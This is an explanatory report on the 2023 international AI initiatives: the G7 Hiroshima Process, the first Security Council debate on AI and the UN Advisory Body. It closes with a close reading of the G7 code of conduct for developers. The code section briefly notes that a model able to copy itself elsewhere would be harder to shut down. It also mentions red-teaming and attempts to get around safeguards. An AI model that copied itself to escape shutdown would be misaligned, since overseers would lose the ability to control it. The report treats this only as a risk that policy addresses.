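# Multilateral AI initiatives of 2023: the G7 Hiroshima Process, the Security Council debate and the UN advisory body

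## The venues and their powers before 2023

Within a few months in 2023, governments took up advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in several international forums. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, began the Hiroshima Process in May. In October it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing "advanced AI systems", its term for the most capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. The UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI in July, and in October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). None of these initiatives created binding rules, largely because of each forum's membership and powers.

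### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union participates fully but is not counted as one of the seven. The group began in 1975 as a meeting of non-communist powers about inflation and recession. According to *What Does the G7 Do?*, an explainer by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, the seven countries still accounted for about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025. The group has no charter or staff of its own, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) says it has "no legal existence". The presidency passes to a different country each year, and that country sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and pays for the work. Japan held the presidency in 2023, which is why the AI process is named after Hiroshima.

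Agreements among G7 leaders are not legally binding. The German Federal Ministry of Health, in *The Group of Seven*, attributes the group's influence to its members' combined political and economic weight. That weight was considerable in AI because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American companies. China, the other large AI power, is not a member. The G7 can therefore agree on a text fairly quickly among like-minded governments, but must then persuade everyone else to care about it.

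The larger Group of Twenty (G20) brings together nineteen countries, including Brazil, China, India and Russia, as well as the EU and the African Union. Its declarations are no more binding than the G7's, and its membership makes them harder to agree on.

### The Security Council and the General Assembly

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter the Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security, and every UN member agrees to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Neither the G7 nor the General Assembly has that kind of power over states.

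Using this power takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. By August 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council*, Russia (with the Soviet Union before it) had blocked 162 resolutions, and the United States had used its veto 95 times. A permanent member that dislikes a text can also abstain and let it pass. The United States and China both hold a veto, so either can stop the Council from imposing measures on AI developers' home countries. Before it can use sanctions or armed force, the Council must also find that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression.

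The Security Council can discuss a subject much more easily than it can act on it. By long practice, adding a subject to the agenda is a procedural matter, which requires any nine votes and is not subject to the veto. The Council could therefore hold a morning meeting on AI in July 2023 without committing anyone to anything.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. They may discuss any subject within the scope of the Charter but can only make recommendations to governments. These pass by simple majority or, on peace and security and some other important questions, by two-thirds. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget, divides the cost among members and can set up subsidiary bodies. Since no country has a veto, a majority of states can create and fund a UN panel on AI over a great power's objections, but they cannot make that power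 follow the panel's advice.

### What the Secretary-General can do alone

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and may not take instructions from any government. The Charter allows him to bring to the Security Council any matter he believes may threaten international peace. Otherwise he can convene people, advise and propose, but he cannot oblige a state to do anything, and he needs governments' support to found an international agency.

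Guterres raised the idea of the Advisory Body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap*, a digest of that plan, lists it among the steps he promised to take himself. He needed no vote to create it, but did not do so until October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations committed no government or company.

### The OECD, GPAI and soft law

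The G7 has no staff of its own, so for the Hiroshima Process it turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries dating from 1961, and to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments and experts.

Fifteen founding members, including India, Mexico, the EU and all the G7 countries, launched GPAI in 2020. Its experts carry out research and advise on policy, but it does not make law. According to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 29 members before it formed a partnership with the OECD in July 2024. The OECD (2024) put that partnership at 44 countries. The membership list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* has since grown to 46 countries and the EU, and does not include China.

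The OECD has some power to bind its members. In the guide to its more than 500 legal instruments, it distinguishes Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, from Recommendations, which have no legal force but which governments are expected to do their best to follow. Recommendations are typical soft law, meaning international rules that states or companies are asked, but not legally required, to follow. The G7's code of conduct is also soft law, as is every older AI instrument described below.

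The OECD (2019) points to its privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, as evidence that soft law can have an effect. Although the OECD is citing its own work, the example is fair, and it suggests that voluntary rules come to matter when national legislators copy them. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, were warier. They warned that many AI initiatives risked a lack of follow-through, with governments signing "lofty declarations" that could be judged only later, by the action that followed.

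### Three kinds of concern

Diplomats in all these forums speak of the "risks" of AI and often mean quite different things.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or of humans losing control of AI systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or permanent collapse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example of catastrophic risk at the UN Security Council's July debate (*9381st meeting*, 2023) when he said that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon.

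Rights concerns cover harms to people's legal and human rights, such as discrimination, surveillance, censorship and loss of privacy. In the 2020 United Nations Roadmap, Guterres cited surveillance tools and facial recognition software, which may misidentify members of some minority groups and can lead to arbitrary arrest.

Development concerns are worries that poorer countries will lack access to AI, a share of its benefits and a say in its rules. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examines the last of these by checking which countries were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and a 2023 statement by G7 ministers. The G7 countries were party to all seven. Another 118 countries were party to none, among them 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group. The result partly reflects the choice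 of sample, which excluded UN instruments and included several initiatives from groups that most countries could not have joined. But much of the early rule-writing happened in those groups.

The three overlap in places. For example, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human control could kill many people, and it also raises the question of who is responsible for a single unlawful death.

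### What existed already

The OECD's 36 members, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019. The document sets out five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to policymakers on matters such as research funding and labour markets. Safety is one concern among several, and mass-casualty scenarios are not a separate category. In June 2019 G20 ministers, including those from China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding set of principles drawn from the OECD's, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* recounts.

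States had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful or indiscriminate arms. They endorsed eleven guiding principles in November 2019. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) states that international humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another principle protects peaceful uses of autonomous technology from any resulting policy. Progress was slow. Article 36 (2019), a campaign group on weapons, pointed out that the 2019 version added a single paragraph to a list that was ready at the end of 2018. The Arms Control Association reported that the November 2019 meeting could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument.

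Guterres issued the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on 11 June 2020, drawing on the work of a panel he had set up two years earlier. Its assessment of AI governance is mostly about development. It reported that developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums or poorly represented in them, that more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles existed with no common platform to connect them, and that public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. The Roadmap also repeated his call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

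The Security Council first discussed AI informally. On 17 May 2021 China, which then held the Council's presidency, organised an Arria-formula meeting with Kenya and Mexico, in cooperation with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. PassBlue's *China's Agenda for May* (2021) describes this type of meeting as an informal gathering open to wider participation by UN members. The organisers' concept note, as summarised in Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), listed AI beside digital technology, biotechnology and material technology, and its questions included how to close the technology gap between countries. Roberts, in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, described disagreements that would return in 2023. Some governments regarded technology policy as a matter for states alone, while others wanted companies,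 researchers and civil society involved. Countries with less access to digital technology felt increasingly insecure, and many speakers wanted the security discussion to cover surveillance, bias and limits on free expression as well as new weapons. The meeting led to no resolution. In July 2023 the British chair spoke of the first-ever discussion of AI in the Council, while the Chinese ambassador recalled that China had brought AI to the Council's attention in 2021. The two statements are compatible because the British meeting was the first formal one.

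In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It has the broadest membership of these instruments and is the most direct on rights, stating that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is also voluntary, and Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of the states adopting it were known to use AI for such surveillance. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not vote.

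### Why 2023 was different

Governments had written all of these texts before most people had used a generative AI system. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months, a figure Guterres quoted to the Security Council. On 30 May 2023 the heads of three companies building such systems, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence public statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published the statement.

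This put catastrophic risk on agendas that until then had mostly covered rights and development, and not everyone welcomed it. Malgieri and Kamath saw a divide between an "existential risk" camp, drawn mainly from the technology industry, and scholars and activists worried about misinformation and human rights in the present. The divide was not quite that clear, since academic researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed the May statement, and in July Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

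### May to December 2023

G20 leaders also met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September. Their declaration, which was mainly about growth and development, reaffirmed their 2019 AI principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. The United Kingdom convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and the EU, acknowledged that these models could cause catastrophic harm.

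| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19–21 May | G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima and call for the Hiroshima Process |
| 30 May | Heads of leading AI companies sign the statement on extinction risk |
| 18 July | The Security Council holds its first formal debate on AI |
| 15 August | China's interim rules on generative AI enter into force |
| 9–10 September | G20 leaders meet in New Delhi |
| Mid-October | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative |
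| 26 October | Guterres announces the Advisory Body |
| 30 October | The G7 publishes its code of conduct; President Joe Biden signs a US executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | The AI Safety Summit takes place at Bletchley Park |
| 6 December | G7 leaders endorse the full set of Hiroshima Process documents |
| 8–9 December | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI |
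| Late December | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |

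## How the G7 process ran, from the May 2023 summit onward

### The May mandate

G7 digital and technology ministers chose the subjects of the Hiroshima Process three weeks before their leaders met. They gathered in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and planned a forum to continue discussing generative AI. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a survey of AI rule-making for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, lists the subjects they had in mind: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

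The leaders took this up on 19 May over a working lunch that lasted about 80 minutes and also covered the world economy and trade, according to *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), from Japan's Cabinet Office. They agreed that ministers should discuss generative AI quickly and report before the end of the year. Their communiqué of 20 May, excerpted in the same document, repeated the ministers' list of suggested topics almost unchanged: governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation", and responsible use.

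The leaders' list did not include catastrophic risk, though it began with "could include topics such as", so the ministers were free to add to it. The communiqué's paragraph on AI names "safety" as one of the values that should guide digital policy, between transparency and protection from online harassment. It also mentions privacy and human rights, but not weapons or loss of control. The next paragraph promises to help other countries widen digital access. The leaders wrote the communiqué ten days before the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk.

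In the communiqué, G7 members accepted in advance that they might use different policy instruments. Common instruments would have been hard to agree on, because the EU was negotiating its AI Act while Japan, as Malgieri and Kamath noted, had no plans for statutory rules on generative AI. They also differed on copyright. Japanese law shielded developers of foundation models from copyright claims over training data, while EU negotiators were considering whether to require developers to respect rights holders' opt-outs.

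### The questionnaire to G7 members

Japan set up a working group on 30 May, which met for the first time the next day. The OECD held an expert meeting on generative AI that day under its mandate from the G7. The OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) warned of serious social, political and economic harm from deepfakes and other manipulated content.

In June Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire about the risks and opportunities of generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The OECD compiled its report in July and August and published it on 7 September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Its first chapter reviews how the technology had developed, and the second presents the governments' answers.

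上河辺 recounts that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. When describing the results to Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner listed disinformation first, then copyright, privacy, and the worsening of bias and discrimination. The governments also hoped for higher productivity, more innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis.

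The commissioner did not include safety and security among the top risks. In their G7 (2023) statement of 7 September, the ministers listed "security and safety" as a key area of concern after transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and fairness. They did not present the list as a ranking, but its order is consistent with the commissioner's account. "Security and safety" is also a broad heading, and a government could have used it to mean hacked chatbots rather than biological weapons.

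The questionnaire is decent evidence of what a handful of governments wanted to discuss in early summer 2023, but a weak guide to how dangerous they thought each risk was, since naming a priority is different from estimating a probability or a death toll. The exercise was also somewhat circular. According to the ministers, the stocktaking started from the priorities in the May communiqué, so governments that had put disinformation and copyright on the agenda in May were likely to name them again in June. The OECD called the results a "snapshot in time".

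### From ten draft principles to eleven

Japan's minister for internal affairs chaired a one-hour online meeting of the ministers on 7 September. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), a one-page summary of the meeting, describes the outcome as interim. The ministers endorsed the OECD's report and set out ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI systems, intended as the basis for a code of conduct. On 30 October the leaders published the code and the final principles, which by then numbered eleven.

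The two lists follow the same order:

| | Draft of 7 September | Change by 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | Covers the whole life of a system, including its development; adds identifying and evaluating risks |
| 2 | Try to find and reduce vulnerabilities after deployment | Drops "endeavor to"; adds incidents and patterns of misuse |
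| 3 | Publicly report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Adds accountability as a purpose |
| 4 | Share information with governments, civil society and academia | Adds industry and the reporting of incidents |
| 5 | Develop and disclose risk management plans and governance policies | Adds implementing them, on a "risk-based approach" |
| 6 | Invest in security, including against insiders | Adds physical security |
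| 7 | Use watermarking or similar techniques to identify AI content | Asks for "reliable" authentication and provenance tools, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 8 | Prioritise research on societal, environmental and safety risks | Replaces "environmental" with "security" |
| 9 | Prioritise AI for problems such as climate, health and education | No change of substance |
| 10 | Develop technical standards and align with them | Asks for adoption of standards "where appropriate" |
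| 11 | (none) | New: data input measures, and protection for personal data and intellectual property |

Most of the edits made the principles more demanding for developers. Under the September draft, a company could have met the fifth principle by writing and publishing a risk policy, but under the October text it also had to carry the policy out. The first principle, which had concentrated on the period before release, now applied throughout development and use. The seventh and tenth principles, however, gained escape clauses.

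The eleventh principle covers privacy and intellectual property. Privacy and copyright had ranked near the top in the questionnaire, but the ten draft principles mentioned privacy only as a kind of policy to disclose and left out intellectual property. The ministers had said in September that they would keep working on both. The final principle asks for "appropriate" measures and protections, a term loose enough to let Japanese and European developers follow quite different copyright laws.

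Much less is known about who wrote what. Malgieri and Kamath reported that the principles and the code were both based on EU and US drafts. They classed the EU's own approach to generative AI as prescriptive and risk-based, the American one as voluntary and industry-led, and the G7's as voluntary, collaborative and risk-based, which combines elements of both. Some of the wording also resembles earlier EU and American texts. "Placement on the market" is a phrase from EU product law, and the items on insider threats and watermarking resemble commitments that American companies had made to the White House in July. This is weak evidence of authorship, because the phrase about the market was already in the September draft and both sides had edited the wording for weeks.

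The European Commission also ran a stakeholder survey in October. CERRE, the think tank of Malgieri and Kamath, whose members include companies as well as regulators and universities, sent in four recommendations. It wanted G7 countries to adapt the EU's risk-based approach to generative AI, with tiered but limited obligations for high-risk uses. It also asked for a collaborative process with many kinds of participant, and for "AI adequacy", modelled on EU data protection law, which lets the Commission recognise another country's rules as good enough. The phrase "risk-based approach" was added to the fifth principle between September and October, but it was already central to the EU's draft AI Act, so it may not have come from the survey. The leaders published the final text before the end of October, which left respondents little time to influence it.

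Neither the questionnaire nor the survey explains how catastrophic risk came into the G7's work. The eleven principles refer only to "risks" in general. The longer code of conduct, which the ministry running the process reproduces on a page called *Documents of Achievement*, calls for developers to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and to models that copy themselves. The May mandate had mentioned neither. The most likely source is the July commitments to the White House, in which the American government and the largest American developers had already accepted tests for such dangers. The timing of the Bletchley Park summit may also have contributed, since the leaders looked forward to it in their G7 (2023) statement of 30 October, two days before it opened.

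### The December framework

The leaders' October statement gave ministers until the end of the year to assemble a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". The ministers endorsed one on 1 December, and the leaders followed five days later. It has four parts:

1. the OECD's report on the questionnaire
2. the guiding principles, in one version for developers and a new version for "all AI actors"
3. the code of conduct for developers
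4. joint projects, among them a "Global Challenge" to test ideas for countering disinformation, with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO as partners

Most of this existed already, except for the project list and the second version of the principles, which extends them to anyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses an advanced AI system. In their G7 (2023) statement, the ministers repeated the eleven October principles word for word and said the principles should apply "when and as relevant and appropriate". They conceded that only developers could carry out some of them. For instance, a school that uses a chatbot cannot guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it can take care with the pupils' data it enters.

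A twelfth principle, which applies to everyone, is that AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, including about risks such as disinformation. They should also share information about new risks and vulnerabilities. Under the framework, users of open-source systems are not exempt. This has some practical importance because there may be no company able to prevent misuse when a person runs an open model at home. But the principle applies only as relevant and appropriate, so users would struggle to know whether they had broken it, and the G7 gave nobody the job of deciding.

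The ministers called the package "the first successful international framework" of its kind and proof that democracies could act quickly. It was finished a little over six months after the summit, which supports the claim about speed, but it was premature to call the framework successful when the code was one month old and no one was yet monitoring it. The G7 acknowledged this gap in its work plan for 2024, which promised a proposal for monitoring tools, a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code, and an effort to seek the support of more governments.

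### Rules for the world from seven countries

The G7 called its principles and code "international", but only its own members and the EU had negotiated them. At the Security Council in July, China's ambassador had already complained of "exclusive small clubs". China has an obvious reason to object because it cannot join the G7, but poorer countries could make the same complaint with more justice. The September statement referred to cooperation with "like-minded" emerging economies, which implies that the others would have to wait. The timing of the consultation also counts against the G7. Japan planned to gather views at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October, but the leaders did not give the instruction to consult governments, academics, companies and civil society in developing and emerging economies until the statement in which they welcomed the finished code.

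Countries outside the G7 may later face the G7's wording as a condition of trade or as a model for their own legislation. A possible defence of the code is that it places no duty on their governments, since it is voluntary and addresses developers, most of the largest of which are based in G7 countries. But the OECD's privacy guidelines did not stay voluntary, and the G7 ministers said in September that their framework should "help guide the development of regulatory and governance regimes".

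The G7 later opened the process to others through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024. The group began with 49 countries and regions. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes them as primarily OECD members. Members are expected to support the spirit of the principles and the code, and they meet to exchange information. Australia, which is not a G7 member, gave as one reason for joining that the group would help bring a range of Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*).

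The Friends Group had 56 members in May 2025, counting the EU, according to Teramura and Iida (2025), *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, a presentation by two of the Japanese officials responsible. Members included India, Viet Nam, Laos and Cambodia but not China, and Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In March 2026 the ministry put the figure at 66 countries and regions in its *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026). Indonesia and Peru, which were not on the May 2025 list, sent ministers to that meeting, and Brazil attended as an observer.

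In February 2025 the group added a Partners' Community for organisations. Teramura and Iida listed 23 members that summer, of which 14 were companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The World Bank, the UN Development Programme and a few civil society groups also joined. The community had 38 members by March 2026.

This answers part of the objection. A government that wants to hear about the Hiroshima Process and comment on it can now do so, and the membership is much more varied than the G7's. But the friends joined after the text was finished, and supporting its spirit gives them no vote on its wording. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the code fits well with the G7 countries' own AI rules, as expected, since those countries negotiated it. They also proposed additions, including guidelines for governments' own use of AI and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.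 Both would matter a great deal to people in countries with weak courts, and a wider group of negotiators might have raised them earlier.

### The Italian, Canadian and French presidencies

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and worked mainly on two promises from the December 2023 plan, wider support and monitoring. In *広島 AI プロセスの成果の前進*, an annex to their 2024 declaration, the G7 ministers pledged to spread the principles and code among partner countries, especially developing and emerging economies, and to introduce tools for checking how organisations applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire for developers. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting*, 20 organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September, and the G7 finalised this reporting framework in December.

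The turn towards adoption began in the same year, when the G7 also produced a toolkit for using AI in government. In it, the OECD (2024) collected examples of public services that already used AI, along with the benefits and difficulties. The toolkit discusses risk, but it is meant for officials who want to use AI.

Under Canada's presidency, the G7 leaders issued a statement titled "AI for Prosperity" on 17 June 2025 and launched an AI Adoption Roadmap. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, notes that the roadmap's section on building trust is based on the Hiroshima Process. In December the G7's industry, digital and technology ministers backed continued use of the reporting framework. The Canadian government also wrote a toolkit to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI on the basis of the Hiroshima Process,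 whose code the leaders had written less than three years earlier for developers of the most advanced systems. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications included the toolkit in its June 2026 guide for organisations, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*.

France held the presidency in 2026, while Japan continued to do much of the work on the Hiroshima Process. The Friends Group met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts, and discussed AI governance and "social deployment", meaning the use of AI across society. The OECD announced a pilot to revise the reporting framework, and the World Bank announced an AI academy to build skills in developing countries. In a voluntary action plan for the year, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) set the aim of "an inclusive AI society" in which everyone can benefit from safe and trustworthy AI.

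The G7's emphasis therefore moved from risk towards adoption, and development concerns became more prominent, especially in the Friends Group. The titles of summit statements slightly exaggerate the change, because the G7 kept the code and built its reporting framework during the same years. It had also been interested in adoption from the start. The May 2023 mandate included the responsible use of generative AI, and the governments' answers that summer listed productivity among its main benefits. The attention to weapons and self-copying models in October 2023 therefore looks like the exception, and the later presidencies returned the G7 to the economic work it had done since 1975.

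## What the G7 code of conduct asks of AI developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It has almost the same eleven headings as the shorter document that accompanied it, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The principles explain most headings in only a paragraph or two. The code adds details a developer would need in order to act, such as a list of risks to test for and the contents of a public report.

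Any organisation, including a university or public body, may endorse the code if it develops "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 did not define "most advanced". Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that it wanted room to adapt as the technology changed. They also point out that possible criteria include the computing power used in training, data set size and the types of input and output, but that none is settled. A developer near the frontier therefore decides for itself whether the code applies.

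The G7 asked organisations to follow the code while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and promised to review and update it in the meantime.

### Testing and mitigation

Under Action 1, the longest, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, starting during development, so that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks". They should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. Developers should also document their measures and try to keep data sets, processes and design decisions traceable, which helps testers look for the cause of a fault.

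In designing the tests, developers should pay attention to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

1. CBRN risks, such as a system that makes it easier to develop, acquire or use weapons, including for non-state actors
2. offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
3. risks to health and safety, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
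4. models that copy themselves or train other models
5. risks to society, individuals and communities, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
6. threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy
7. a chain reaction from a single event, affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

Developers should then work with others to assess and adopt measures against these risks, "in particular systemic risks", a term the G7 also left undefined.

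Only the item on chain reactions indicates the scale of the harm. "Domain activity" presumably means a field of activity, such as banking or hospital care. A disaster that killed much of a city's population would be catastrophic, and so would many attacks with the weapons in the first item. But the code does not mention human extinction, the subject of the statement that AI company heads had signed in May, or name loss of human control as a risk. The item on self-copying models comes closest to the latter, since a model that could copy itself elsewhere would be harder to shut down.

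Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider paying outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.

### Disclosure

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should describe the safety, security and human rights evaluations, the system's important limitations, its effects on matters such as bias and privacy, and the results of red-teaming. It should be clear enough for deployers and users to understand the system's output.

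Under Action 4, developers should share information with each other and with governments, civil society and academia. This includes evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities, intended or not, and on attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also join or set up bodies that work on shared standards and practices. They may protect their intellectual property when they report.

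Under Action 5, a developer should write, carry out and publish its rules for governing AI and managing risk, keep them up to date and train its staff in them. These rules cover privacy, including the privacy of user prompts.

### Security and content marking

Under Action 6, developers should protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with physical security and cybersecurity. They should store the weights in a secure environment with limited access and have a programme for detecting threats from their own staff. Security also matters for the other actions, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

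In Action 7, the G7 asks developers to use reliable methods, such as watermarks, to show users that AI generated a piece of content, "where technically feasible". The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from their systems. The G7 also encourages labels so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

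### Research, public benefit, standards and data

Under Action 8, developers should prioritize research on reducing risks and invest in ways to reduce them. Possible subjects include democratic values, children, copyright, disinformation and the environmental effects of AI. Under Action 9, developers should prioritize systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", especially the climate crisis, global health and education. They should also support digital literacy.

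Under Action 10, developers should help write international technical standards and use them where appropriate, for testing, cybersecurity and watermarking. Action 11 encourages them to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property. It ends with a reminder that organisations "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks".

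Several of the code's eleven actions overlap. The law scholar Sanchez-Graells argued in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* that Actions 1, 2 and 5 all describe risk management, and that the G7 could have reduced the eleven to a core of about five. On this view, most of the code's value is in its more specific passages, such as those on which risks to test for and what a report should contain.

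### The White House list

Many of those passages came from the United States. On 21 July 2023 a group of American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives their text and includes a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The first commitment lists five subjects for red-teaming, all of which reappear in Action 1.

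| Risk in the G7 code | White House version | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Added nuclear risks and non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities | Very little; it kept a caveat about useful defensive applications |
| Health and safety | System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Added health and safety, and interference with critical infrastructure |
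| Self-copying models | Models that copy themselves | Added models that train other models |
| Societal risks | Societal risks such as bias and discrimination | Added risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| Democratic values and human rights | None | New item |
| Chain reactions | None | New item |

All eight American commitments have a counterpart among the G7's actions. The items on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and self-copying match nearly word for word, as does the passage on insider threats in Action 6. The three G7 actions without a direct counterpart cover risk management policies, technical standards, and data and intellectual property.

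This is further evidence that the G7's attention to weapons and self-copying models came from the American commitments. The G7's own additions to the list of risks were mostly about rights, apart from the item on chain reactions and some smaller extensions. The wording alone does not show which government asked for these additions.

The G7 also softened the American text in one important place. The companies had promised to give "significant attention" to the five subjects, whereas organisations in the G7 code commit to devote attention to the seven risks "as appropriate". The word "commit" made sense in the White House document because the companies were making the promises themselves, but it is a little odd in the G7 code, which governments wrote and no company had signed.

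In other ways the G7 asked for more. Where the American commitments refer to particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 or any other model released by July 2023, so a company could leave its existing products unchanged. The G7 made no such exception. The American watermarking commitment covers only audio and visual content, whereas Action 7 could also cover text if the technology allows.

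### Rights and development in the code

Rights first appear in the preamble, under which organisations should respect the rule of law, human rights, due process, diversity, fairness and democracy, and companies should act in line with the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. The code's only "must" is also in the preamble, and it applies to states rather than developers. It requires states to abide by their obligations under international human rights law, which already bind them, so it creates no new duty.

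Human rights have the most practical effect in Actions 1 and 3. A developer that follows both will test its system for bias and threats to human rights, then publish the evaluations. Action 8 adds research on human rights and on protecting children and vulnerable groups, and Action 11 deals with biased data, privacy and copyright. Sanchez-Graells objected that parts of these actions restate existing legal duties as requests. Data protection and copyright law already bind companies, yet Action 11 "encourages" safeguards and mentions compliance with the law only at the end. Sanchez-Graells thought the G7 should have started from the legal duties and renewed its members' promise to enforce them.

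Neither the principles nor the code mentions gender. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) searched the main international AI documents for explicit references to gender and for broader ideas that might cover it. In the G7's texts she found only broader ideas, such as fairness, non-discrimination and the prevention of harmful bias. The code also does not explicitly call for diversity in the teams that build AI. The omission of gender is noticeable because the G7 presents its code as building on the OECD principles, which mention gender inequality once, and because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has a whole policy area on gender. A developer could still test for bias against women under Action 1, but the code would not prompt it to.

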